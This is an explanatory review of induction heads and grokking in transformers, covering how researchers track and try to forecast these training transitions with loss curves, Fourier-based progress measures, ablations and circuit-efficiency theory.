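# Induction heads and grokking as tests of methods for tracking how neural networks develop

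## The two transitions and what it means to track them

Grokking and the formation of induction heads are two abrupt changes that researchers have observed in neural networks during training. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's errors. The improvement is gradual on average, but a particular ability can be absent for thousands of steps and then appear within a short stretch of training, called a transition.

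An induction head is a small component of a language model that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a surname followed "Mrs" earlier, the head makes the same surname more likely after the next "Mrs". These heads form in a narrow window early in training. In grokking, a network that has memorised its training examples keeps failing on new ones for a long time and then, with no change in the training procedure, starts to get them right.

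Researchers understand the mechanisms behind these two transitions better than those behind almost any other, so the transitions are good test cases for methods of tracking how a network develops. The practical interest is in forecasting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, points out that if a capability can appear after a little more training, tests of a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one.

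### Some vocabulary

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most of the networks in this literature are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every position in the sequence and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then takes a weighted mix of information from them. A layer may also contain a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability.

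The loss measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. Researchers compute training loss on the examples used to update the weights and test loss on examples they hold back. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step, so a weight stays large only if updates from the training data keep offsetting this.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Most tracking methods work on checkpoints, so they can date a change only to within the gap between two checkpoints. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) therefore spaces its thirty checkpoints more closely near the start of training. It uses two within the first million tokens, then one every million up to ten million, then the rest at widening intervals up to a billion.

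### How the induction circuit works

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic named induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit, a set of network parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the model has read the tokens A B C A and must predict the next one. The pattern suggests B, since B followed A last time.

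The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the current position's vector.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful, since no token comes before |
| 2 | B | "the token before this was A" |
| 3 | C | "the token before this was B" |
| 4 | A | "the token before this was C" |

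The induction head sits in a later layer and acts at position 4, where the current token is A. It attends to positions marked as coming right after an A, and position 2 is the only one. The head copies the identity of the token there, B, which raises the logit for B.

The circuit works for any tokens A and B, so it also works on sequences that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues use this to define induction heads. They feed a model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again, and they count a head as an induction head if, during the repetition, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and its output raises that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, having memorised common phrases doesn't help.

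This takes two layers because a first-layer head cannot identify a position by the token before it. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a "query", computed from the vector at the current position, with a "key", computed from the vector at each position it might attend to. A better match gets more weight. In the first layer, those vectors contain only the token and its place in the sequence, so the key at position 2 reflects the token B and the number 2, but not the neighbouring A. A first-layer head acting at position 4 therefore cannot pick out position 2 as "the one after an A". It can find position 1, which holds the same token as position 4, but copying from there yields another A.

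A one-layer model can still store fixed associations, such as "if the current token is A and B occurred earlier, make B more likely". Such a rule needs a separate entry for each pair of tokens, and it wrongly favors B in a text where A was followed by D and B appeared elsewhere. Olsson and colleagues report induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but none in one-layer models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* cites earlier theoretical work according to which a single layer can do the task if its vectors grow exponentially longer, but nobody builds language models that way.

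The circuit is of interest beyond literal copying because it forms at the same time as a jump in in-context learning, the degree to which earlier text helps a model predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measure this as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. They argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as correlational for large ones.

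### Grokking on modular addition

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several small algorithmic tasks. Most later work builds on the version in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 plus 50 gives 37. The network receives three tokens, "a b =", and must produce the answer at the position of the equals sign.

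There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues train on 30% of them, about 3,830, and test on the rest. The network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and a 512-unit MLP. Every update uses the whole training set, so one epoch (one pass through the data) is also one step, and training runs for 40,000 epochs. Weight decay is set to 1, which is strong. With a learning rate of 0.001, it shrinks each weight by 0.1% at every step.

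Training accuracy soon reaches 100% while test accuracy stays low. At this stage the network has in effect stored a table of answers. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. By then the network no longer depends on stored answers and instead adds by turning numbers into rotations around a circle. Someone who stopped training at epoch 5,000 would naturally conclude that the network had overfitted and that more training was pointless. The paper plots five random seeds (different random starting weights), and all five show the same delayed rise. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking when they removed regularisation (pressures such as weight decay).

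Grokking provides a cleaner experimental setting than language modelling, but a more unusual one. The data set is tiny, the network passes over it thousands of times, and weight decay is unusually heavy. Barez and colleagues caution that no study has yet shown that quantitative findings from this setting carry over to training large language models.

### When the change comes, and what is changing

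A tracking method can show when a transition happens during training or what is changing inside the network. A method that does one well may not do the other well.

A sudden drop in test loss shows when a network changed but not what changed. A similarity score between two checkpoints has the same limit. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses such a score to compare separately trained models, warns that the score does not identify which features the models share. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge a similar limit in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Their preferred measure, which is geometric, can detect a change that nobody knew to look for, but researchers still have to interpret the change. Taking apart the finished network, as Nanda and colleagues did, explains the mechanism but does not by itself show when it formed.

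A transition may also have one date for the network's internal mechanism and another for its behaviour. Barez and colleagues stress that a mechanism can grow slowly inside a network whose behaviour changes abruptly.

### Event, lead time, false alarm

A warning can therefore be called early only relative to a fixed point. That point is the event, the first moment when the capability crosses a threshold that the researchers set in advance.

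*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) argues that "the induction phase transition" can refer to two different events in models of about a billion parameters: the formation of the induction circuit, and the point at which many heads start to direct their attention to the first token of the text. In the study's models trained on one of its data sets, these events are a factor of 10 to 20 apart in training tokens. It therefore matters which event is meant, because a signal could look very early when compared with one and useless when compared with the other.

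*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives the most explicit definitions. It requires the threshold to be an absolute level of behaviour. For induction, a model must predict a repeated random sequence better than an unrepeated one by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. A nat is a unit of loss, and a difference of 2 nats means the probability of the right token is roughly seven times higher. An earlier rule set the threshold at half of each run's own maximum. It failed because one freak value late in training changed the maximum, which changed the date assigned to the event. The maximum also cannot be known until the run is over.

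A hypothetical run shows how the other terms work. A network trains for 20,000 steps, and the researchers decide beforehand that the event is the first time test accuracy passes 90%. This happens at step 10,000. A monitor that tracks some internal quantity raises an alarm at step 8,000, so its lead time is 2,000 steps. If the alarm had come at step 10,300, the monitor would have received no credit under Howe's scoring, and if it had never come, the monitor would have missed the event.

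Lead time means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs without the capability in which the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor raises an alarm in three out of ten such runs, its false-alarm rate is 30%. A monitor that raises an alarm at step 1 of every run would have a lead of 9,999 steps here, but it would be worthless because its false-alarm rate would be 100%.

Runs of this kind are scarce. A grokking run that stops at epoch 5,000 does not really qualify, because the capability was already developing and an alarm would have been correct. Howe built suitable runs by removing all repetition from the training text, so that the model had nothing to learn induction from, or by giving the model only one layer, which is too few for induction to form. Howe notes that no public collection of models includes runs like these.

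A lead time is useful in practice only if researchers can compute the signal during training. A retrospective signal is one they can compute only with knowledge of the finished network or the whole training run. For example, suppose the monitor's internal quantity depends on the weights at step 20,000. Its curve might turn at step 8,000, well before the event, but nobody could have plotted it at that point. The progress measures of Nanda and colleagues are retrospective because they depend on a handful of frequencies read off the trained network. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede behavioural ones is retrospective.

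A method's label can change, however. Once researchers know from earlier runs that a previous-token head appears before an induction head, they can look for previous-token heads during a new run, as Howe did.

A progress measure is a quantity that changes more smoothly than the capability and begins to change before it. The lead can be disappointingly short. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted one of the measures of Nanda and colleagues to a simpler task, deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even. The measure began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did, on a task where an example run took about 9,600 epochs to reach 95% test accuracy.

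### Five families of method

Researchers have followed the two transitions with five kinds of measurement.

- Loss and accuracy curves record how well the network predicts, and require only its outputs.
- Circuit-based measures start from a known mechanism and compute how much of it is present, for example how much attention a head pays to the preceding token.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the network's frozen activations (its internal vectors) to test whether some piece of information is readable from them.
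- Measures of representational similarity, chiefly centered kernel alignment or CKA, score from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs.
- The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the tolerance for loss falls, with lower values for simpler solutions.

No study appears to have applied all five to a single training run for either transition. On induction heads, Hoogland and colleagues come closest, with loss, LLC and circuit scores for the same small two-layer language model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) continues that work with versions of the LLC for parts of the network and for particular kinds of text. Howe compared loss, a circuit score and behaviour on the same 30 runs, but did not include the LLC.

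The measurements for grokking are more scattered. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tracked accuracy, linear probes and several geometric properties of the activations on addition modulo 113. One of their measures is related to CKA, but it compares the network's features with the correct labels rather than comparing two sets of activations. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) combines measures similar to those of Nanda and colleagues with measures of the activations' shape and dimension, again on modular addition.

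LLC estimates for grokking come from other networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) used two-layer networks that square their inputs and have no attention. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated the LLC at 100 checkpoints of a small MLP that learned addition modulo 53. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) presents loss curves, linear probes and CKA side by side, but its networks learn geometric facts about the positions of cities.

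We cannot tell from the published work, for instance, whether the LLC starts to fall before a linear probe starts to succeed in a grokking network. Both have been measured, but in networks with different architectures, so a difference in timing could come from the networks as easily as from the methods.

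## What loss and accuracy curves show

Every training run produces a loss curve with almost no extra work, so it is the natural first place to look for a transition. The training loss changes visibly when induction heads form, but it barely changes during grokking, which researchers need held-out examples to see.

### The bump in the language-modelling loss

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. In models with more than one layer, they found a bump in the loss curve between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is 1–2% of the way through training for their large models. A loss curve normally flattens as training goes on, but at the bump it becomes steeper for a while and then flattens again. The loss does not have to rise. The curve steepens like this nowhere else in training. One-layer models, which don't form induction heads, have no bump.

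The loss is an average over many tokens, so a new skill that affects few of them, such as arithmetic, would barely change it. A visible bump in the loss curve therefore suggests that the model's predictions changed on a large share of ordinary text.

The in-context learning score (loss at token 500 minus loss at token 50, averaged over many passages) shows that the models became better at using earlier context. If a model's loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, its score is −0.4, which Olsson and colleagues would describe as 0.4 nats of in-context learning. Their models had less than 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 afterwards, which means that the extra context made the right token roughly one and a half times as likely. The figure then stayed at that level for the rest of training, and it was about the same across model sizes. The two token positions are arbitrary,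 but other choices gave the same pattern.

The mechanism can keep developing while the score stays constant. Predictions at token 50 also improve during training, so the same gain over them is probably harder to achieve.

The coincidence in timing is only partial evidence that induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues ruled out a scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and some small models trained on different data went through the same change. But they chose the highlighted window from the slope of the in-context score, so the jump in that score must fall inside it. The independent evidence is that the loss bump and the induction heads appear there too. For the large models they had only about 15 checkpoints, which makes it less surprising that these changes seem to coincide. They also raise the possibility that models learn at this point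 to combine layers in general, and that induction heads are only one result. Their interventions on the circuit test the causal link more directly than the curves do.

### Taking the average apart

A loss curve reduces thousands of predictions to one number per checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues recovered some of the lost detail with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the directions in which a set of data points varies most.

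1. They fixed a set of 10,000 tokens, each from a different passage.
2. They ran every checkpoint of several models on those passages and recorded the loss on each chosen token. Each checkpoint thus became a list of 10,000 numbers.
3. They applied PCA to all the lists together and kept the two directions with the most variation.
4. They plotted each checkpoint as a point in that plane and followed the points in order of training.

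A made-up example with two tokens shows why such a path can turn. One token is a common word, and the other completes a name that appeared earlier in the passage. Both start with a loss of 8. The model first learns word frequencies, and the losses become 3 and 8. Then it learns to copy from context, and they become 3 and 1. The average falls from 8 to 5.5 to 2, which looks like a steady decline. Plotted against each other, the two losses trace a right angle, with the corner where the model began learning to copy.

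In all the real models except the one-layer model, the path turned sharply during the same window as the bump. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the loss on the end of a repeated "The Dursleys" fell steeply, but the loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This rise suggests that the model had started to copy earlier patterns, since a general improvement in English would not be expected to make it worse at that token.

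A bend in a PCA plot is weak evidence of a transition by itself. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that even a long random walk in many dimensions traces smooth, regular curves when projected onto its principal components. They studied PCA of weights, but the same caution plausibly applies to PCA of losses. The plot can also show a transition only in retrospect, because its axes depend on checkpoints from the whole run.

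The method also works on grokking. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and applied PCA to its losses on individual held-out examples. The model's path through the PCA plot changed direction exactly when the held-out loss dropped, so PCA did not show the change any earlier than the ordinary test curve.

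### Why training loss barely moves before grokking

The loss on a single training example is log(1 + e^−m), where the margin *m* is the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds the combined score of all the wrong ones. At a margin of 5 the loss is about 0.007, and at 10 it is about 0.00005. Once a network has memorised its training set, the margins are large and the loss can barely fall further. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) points out that in standard 32-bit arithmetic the computed loss becomes exactly zero at a margin of about 16.6, because the computer adds e^−m to 1 and rounds the result back to 1.

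A network that has memorised its training questions and a network that can add will both answer those questions correctly, so only held-out questions can distinguish them. Language models are mostly trained on each passage only once, so their training loss measures performance on new text. This is why the formation of induction heads is visible in their training loss.

Even test loss shows little about how the network changes during the plateau. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, training and test loss both stayed flat from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, while the sum of the squared weights kept falling.

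### Spikes in the training loss

In some grokking runs, the training loss repeatedly jumps up and falls back long after memorisation. Thilak and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, named these spikes slingshots and reported that, without explicit regularisation, grokking happened almost only when they began. That would make the spikes an attractive marker of grokking, since they are visible without test data.

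Later work traced the spikes to rounding. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed them. When the 32-bit loss rounds to zero, the training signal for the right answer disappears, while tiny signals for the wrong answers remain. The optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the signal, so it becomes extremely sensitive when signals are tiny. Eventually some example's margin falls back below the rounding threshold, its signal returns, and Adam makes an update about 50 times larger than the one before. The network's predictions become almost random, and the loss rises sharply.

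The spikes can still matter for generalisation. On modular division without weight decay, Liu and colleagues saw test accuracy rise with each spike until it reached 100% after 500,000 steps. But on another modular task without weight decay, Barron and colleagues saw one spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. When they corrected the rounding error, the spikes vanished and test accuracy rose smoothly to 85%. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, networks trained with the corrected loss grokked faster and reached 100% test accuracy in every run, compared with an average of 94% with the standard loss. Networks can therefore grok without the spikes, and a spike alone is not evidence that a network is about to generalise.

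### Early oscillations as a predictor

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for a sign of grokking much earlier in training. They took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow downward trend, and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations, which is essentially their variance. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 over a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths, then mapped this energy and the validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out examples) after 10,000 steps across the grid. The two maps looked similar. In one example run, the network memorised its training set within 300 steps and generalised at around step 7,000, so a correct prediction at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps before generalisation.

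This observation is promising, but it has not yet been tested as a warning signal. Notsawo and colleagues set no threshold and reported no rate of misses or false alarms. They counted every run that generalised as grokking, even without a long delay, and a run that failed to generalise within its allotted steps might have done so later. They also noted that large learning rates increase oscillations without necessarily leading to grokking. Since the learning rate and weight decay varied between runs, some of the match between the signal and the outcome may reflect settings known before training began.

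Howe later used the oscillation measure as a baseline in a study of 466 grokking runs, in which alarms built on a single signal failed on runs that resembled grokking but never generalised. Howe also classes the measure as a predictor of whether a run will grok, not of when. The work on rounding weakens part of the original motivation for the measure, because Notsawo and colleagues had cited the apparent link between slingshots and grokking. But oscillations in the first 400 steps may have a different cause from spikes that appear long after memorisation, so the rounding result may not apply to the early oscillations.

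### Can the metric create the jump?

Accuracy counts an answer as right or wrong, so a small improvement in the underlying error can flip many answers at once. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, built a model in which this explains the whole effect. A linear "student" learns to imitate a linear "teacher" on random inputs. The loss L is the mean squared error, and an answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. The errors follow a bell curve with variance L, which gives

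accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L)),

where erf is the standard error function. When the loss equals the threshold, accuracy is 68%.

Test loss lags behind training loss in this model because the student is slow to correct its errors in directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. Those errors add little to the training loss but contribute fully to the test loss. With 0.9 input dimensions per training example, the formula gives a test loss about 380 times the training loss late in training.

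In a simpler invented case, the threshold is 0.001, the test loss is always 100 times the training loss, and both fall tenfold every 1,000 steps.

| Step | Training loss | Training accuracy | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 25% | 1 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 68% | 0.1 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 25% |
| 3,000 | 0.00001 | 100% | 0.001 | 68% |
| 4,000 | 0.000001 | 100% | 0.0001 | 99.8% |

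Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is an artefact of how they define accuracy rather than a transition from memorisation to understanding. In the accuracy columns, training accuracy is almost perfect at step 2,000, when test accuracy is only 25%. Test accuracy catches up 2,000 steps later, although the student does nothing new between those steps. The losses also fall without oscillating, so this kind of grokking doesn't require oscillations either.

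*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cites the point that grokking often looks striking because of the chosen metric, while plots of the loss are less remarkable. This is a fair warning about accuracy curves, but it does not explain away grokking in modular addition. Levi and colleagues themselves call the direct link between loss and accuracy a peculiarity of their model. In the table, the test loss has already fallen by 99% from its initial value when test accuracy reaches 25%. In the run of Nanda and colleagues, the test loss stayed high for some 8,000 epochs after memorisation and then dropped suddenly. Because the loss involves no threshold, a cut-off in the accuracy measure cannot produce that delay or that drop, although it can sharpen the accuracy curve.

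The objection is even weaker for the induction bump, which appears in the loss itself. It also doesn't account for all sudden gains in language models. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compared the log-probabilities that a model gave to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. For most grammatical phenomena, the difference between the two, which is a continuous measure, grew over the same stretch of training as accuracy did.

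### From a curve to a cause

In the same grammar study, different grammatical abilities improved at different checkpoints while the overall training loss declined smoothly. Because the loss is an average, a smooth curve does not rule out abrupt changes. The bump from induction heads is visible because copying helps on so much text at once.

A bend in a loss curve shows that something changed and roughly when. It gives little warning. In Howe's language models, even the best loss threshold came only 50 steps before the event. Hu and colleagues observe that a language model's loss can rise because of a batch of gibberish or because the model is developing in-context learning, and a researcher cannot tell which from the curve alone. The delay in grokking is just as ambiguous. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) shows in a simple setting that a model can come close to learning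 the useful feature while its test accuracy stays low because it still fits some irrelevant detail. On an accuracy curve, that model looks the same as one that has not yet found the feature.

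## Progress measures built from the addition algorithm

Nanda and colleagues wanted to find out what happens inside a network during the long plateau before it groks. They first worked out how a fully trained network performs addition modulo 113, then measured how much of that procedure each earlier checkpoint contained.

### Addition as rotation

Counting modulo 113 is like walking round a circle in 113 equal steps, since the last step leads back to the start. If each step instead covers 14/113 of the circle, about 44.6 degrees, the walker still returns to the start after 113 steps, but makes 14 full turns. The number of turns is the frequency. At frequency *k*, the number *a* corresponds to the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and adding two numbers means adding their angles.

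The network in the main run relies on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. The computation at each frequency has three steps.

1. The embedding, a table that gives every token its starting vector, supplies the cosines and sines of *wa* and *wb*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle. For the cosine, the rule is cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and a similar rule gives the sine.
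3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*). The values cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) never change, so the network can store them in its weights.

The logit for *c* is the sum of the third step's results over the five frequencies. All five cosines equal 1 when *c* is the right answer, but for a wrong answer their values differ and partly cancel. The table shows this for 100 plus 50, with all five frequencies weighted equally for simplicity.

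| Candidate answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 (off by 1) | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 (off by 8) | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 (off by 16) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 alone gives 45 and 37 nearly the same score, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost one full turn. Adding frequency 35 separates the two scores. With all five frequencies, no wrong answer scores higher than 2.59.

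McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, explain why so few frequencies are enough by comparing the method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each frequency narrows down the answer in a similar way, though only approximately. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies required grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer 0.4 ahead of every wrong one.

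They also argue that two mechanisms that had looked like different algorithms are versions of this same narrowing-down procedure. Some networks add the two angles, as above, while others average the two points on the circle (the "pizza" circuit).

### Evidence from ablations

Regular waves in the weights could be a by-product that the network doesn't use. Nanda and colleagues tested this with ablations, deleting parts of the computation and measuring the damage. They identified ten directions in the MLP's output, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency.

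| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP output | 0.00000012 |
| Delete the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

A network that guessed uniformly among 113 answers would have a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Deleting everything except those directions improves the network, which suggests that the rest is mostly noise. The individual neurons also fit the explanation. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounts for over 85% of the neuron's variation, and replacing those 433 with the corresponding formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

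The other four random seeds gave the same result with different frequencies, three or four in each network. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and keeping only those frequencies cut it to less than a third. This is unusually strong evidence about a mechanism because it shows that the frequencies are both necessary and sufficient for low loss.

The cosines fit the logits less closely in networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) instead of weight decay. At the lowest dropout rate, they explained only 71–74% of the variation in the logits, compared with 95% in the main network.

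### Restricted and excluded loss

Researchers compute the two progress measures by applying these ablations to every checkpoint. For each candidate answer, the logits for all pairs of inputs form a 113 by 113 grid. A Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a sum of waves, so researchers can delete some waves, convert the rest back to logits and compute the loss.

- Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies, plus a constant.
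- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing the key frequencies and keeping everything else.

Stored answers have no simple wave pattern, so they spread over many frequencies and survive when five are removed. The measure uses training data because stored answers help only on that data.

| | A network that has memorised | A network that adds by rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | low | low |
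| Test loss | high | low |
| Restricted loss | high | low |
| Excluded loss | low | high |

During training, a network can still fail on test questions while part of its output already comes from the addition circuit. Restricted loss can detect that part.

### Three phases

On the main run, the measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
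|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The addition circuit starts to form about 8,000 epochs before the test loss drops. Throughout that time, the network keeps answering its training questions correctly but relies less and less on stored answers.

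The test loss doesn't improve at first because the memorised part still interferes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on an unfamiliar question the circuit adds 5 to the logit of the right answer while the memorised part adds 12 to the logit of a wrong one. The network answers wrongly. If the memorised part later shrinks until it adds only 4, the network answers correctly, even though the circuit is no stronger. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, the network's accuracy improved before training had removed the interfering part.

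During cleanup, the sum of squared weights falls more sharply than before, and the weights become much more concentrated on a few frequencies.

All five seeds went through the same phases and had memorised the training set by about epoch 1,400, but they then took different amounts of time to form the circuit and clean up. Knowing exactly when circuit formation began would therefore not have been enough to predict when a network would generalise.

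### What weight decay does

After memorisation, the training loss is close to zero and its gradient is small, but weight decay continues to shrink the weights. A network needs larger weights to store thousands of separate answers than to compute them all with a single rule. Shifting from stored answers to the rule therefore lets the weights shrink without making the training predictions worse.

The excluded loss supports this explanation. Without weight decay, it never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form. The test curve alone could not have shown whether the circuit was absent or had formed but was masked by memorisation. Stronger weight decay made networks grok sooner. Dropout at moderate rates also produced grokking in all three seeds, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this penalty pushes the network to use few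 neurons, whereas the rotation method needs many.

Muşat (2024) points out in *Clustering and Alignment* that the phases describe what happened but not how each training step caused it. Muşat trained a much smaller network on addition modulo 17, with only two numbers in each token's vector, so the vectors can be plotted as points. In successful runs, the points formed grids or circles, and circles gave higher accuracy. The number of circles in 100 runs ranged from 0 to 18, depending on the weight decay. Muşat's explanation is that weight decay keeps the next layer's weights small but does not constrain their direction. Those weights then line up with the sums they must detect, which pulls the points into a circle.

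### Competition between two circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) turned the argument about weight size into a theory with testable predictions. They define a circuit's efficiency as how large a logit it produces for a given parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). In their account, grokking requires a memorising circuit that the network learns quickly and a more efficient generalising circuit that it learns slowly.

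Suppose the memorising circuit needs a norm of 8 to produce a logit of 10, and the generalising circuit needs a norm of only 4. The weight-decay penalty grows with the square of the norm, so it is four times as large for the memorising circuit. Once both circuits exist, training can lower the total penalty by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

The amount of training data determines which circuit is more efficient. Memorising requires more storage for every additional example, while a rule that already gives the right answer needs no change. The rule should therefore become more efficient than memorising above some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113.

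They first measured each circuit on its own. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger norms to produce the same logits as the dataset grew. Networks that had switched almost entirely to the rotation method needed the same norm at every dataset size. The results varied a lot between seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

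The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained a network on every pair of numbers and then continued training on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero. The network lost the rule even though the subset contained no new examples, because storing a few answers required smaller weights than keeping the rule. As predicted, the drop in accuracy was sharp and came at the same subset size for different strengths of weight decay.

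Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might settle on a mixture. To look for this, Varma and colleagues ran ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended at an intermediate test accuracy, including one that reached 83%. They call this semi-grokking. It is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking, because the theory permits semi-grokking but does not require it. They also suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

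One earlier result is hard to reconcile with the theory of Varma and colleagues, which says that the strength of weight decay should affect how long grokking takes but not which circuit the network ends up using. On addition modulo 53, Nanda and colleagues saw no generalisation with a weight decay of 1 but did see it with 5. They suggest that a network can memorise a small table of answers with such small weights that only strong weight decay favours the rule. The result and the theory could both be right if the networks with weaker weight decay would have grokked eventually.

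Varma and colleagues say that their theory's biggest limitation is its reliance on weight decay, since some networks grok without it. They speculate that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. The theory also does not explain why the generalising circuit develops slowly, so it can explain which circuit eventually dominates, but it cannot predict when.

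### Why the measures give no forecast

Restricted and excluded loss can only be computed after training, because they depend on key frequencies taken from the finished network. Another seed used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, so knowing the frequencies from one run doesn't help with the next. Circuit formation began 8,000 epochs before the drop in test loss, but this gap gave no advance warning, because nobody could have computed the curves then and nobody had set a threshold for an alarm.

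Nanda and colleagues mention a partial solution to the first obstacle, which is to compute the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and take the highest value. The resulting curves look broadly similar, and computing them requires only the current checkpoint. A researcher would still have to know in advance that the network will solve the task with rotations, but could learn this from earlier runs.

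The lack of a threshold is harder to overcome. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when a network will generalise, because they have no general way to tell how far a measure must move first. They also call for measures that do not depend on the task. Two candidates are the local learning coefficient and the overall size of the weights, which *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) relates to the length of the delay before generalisation.

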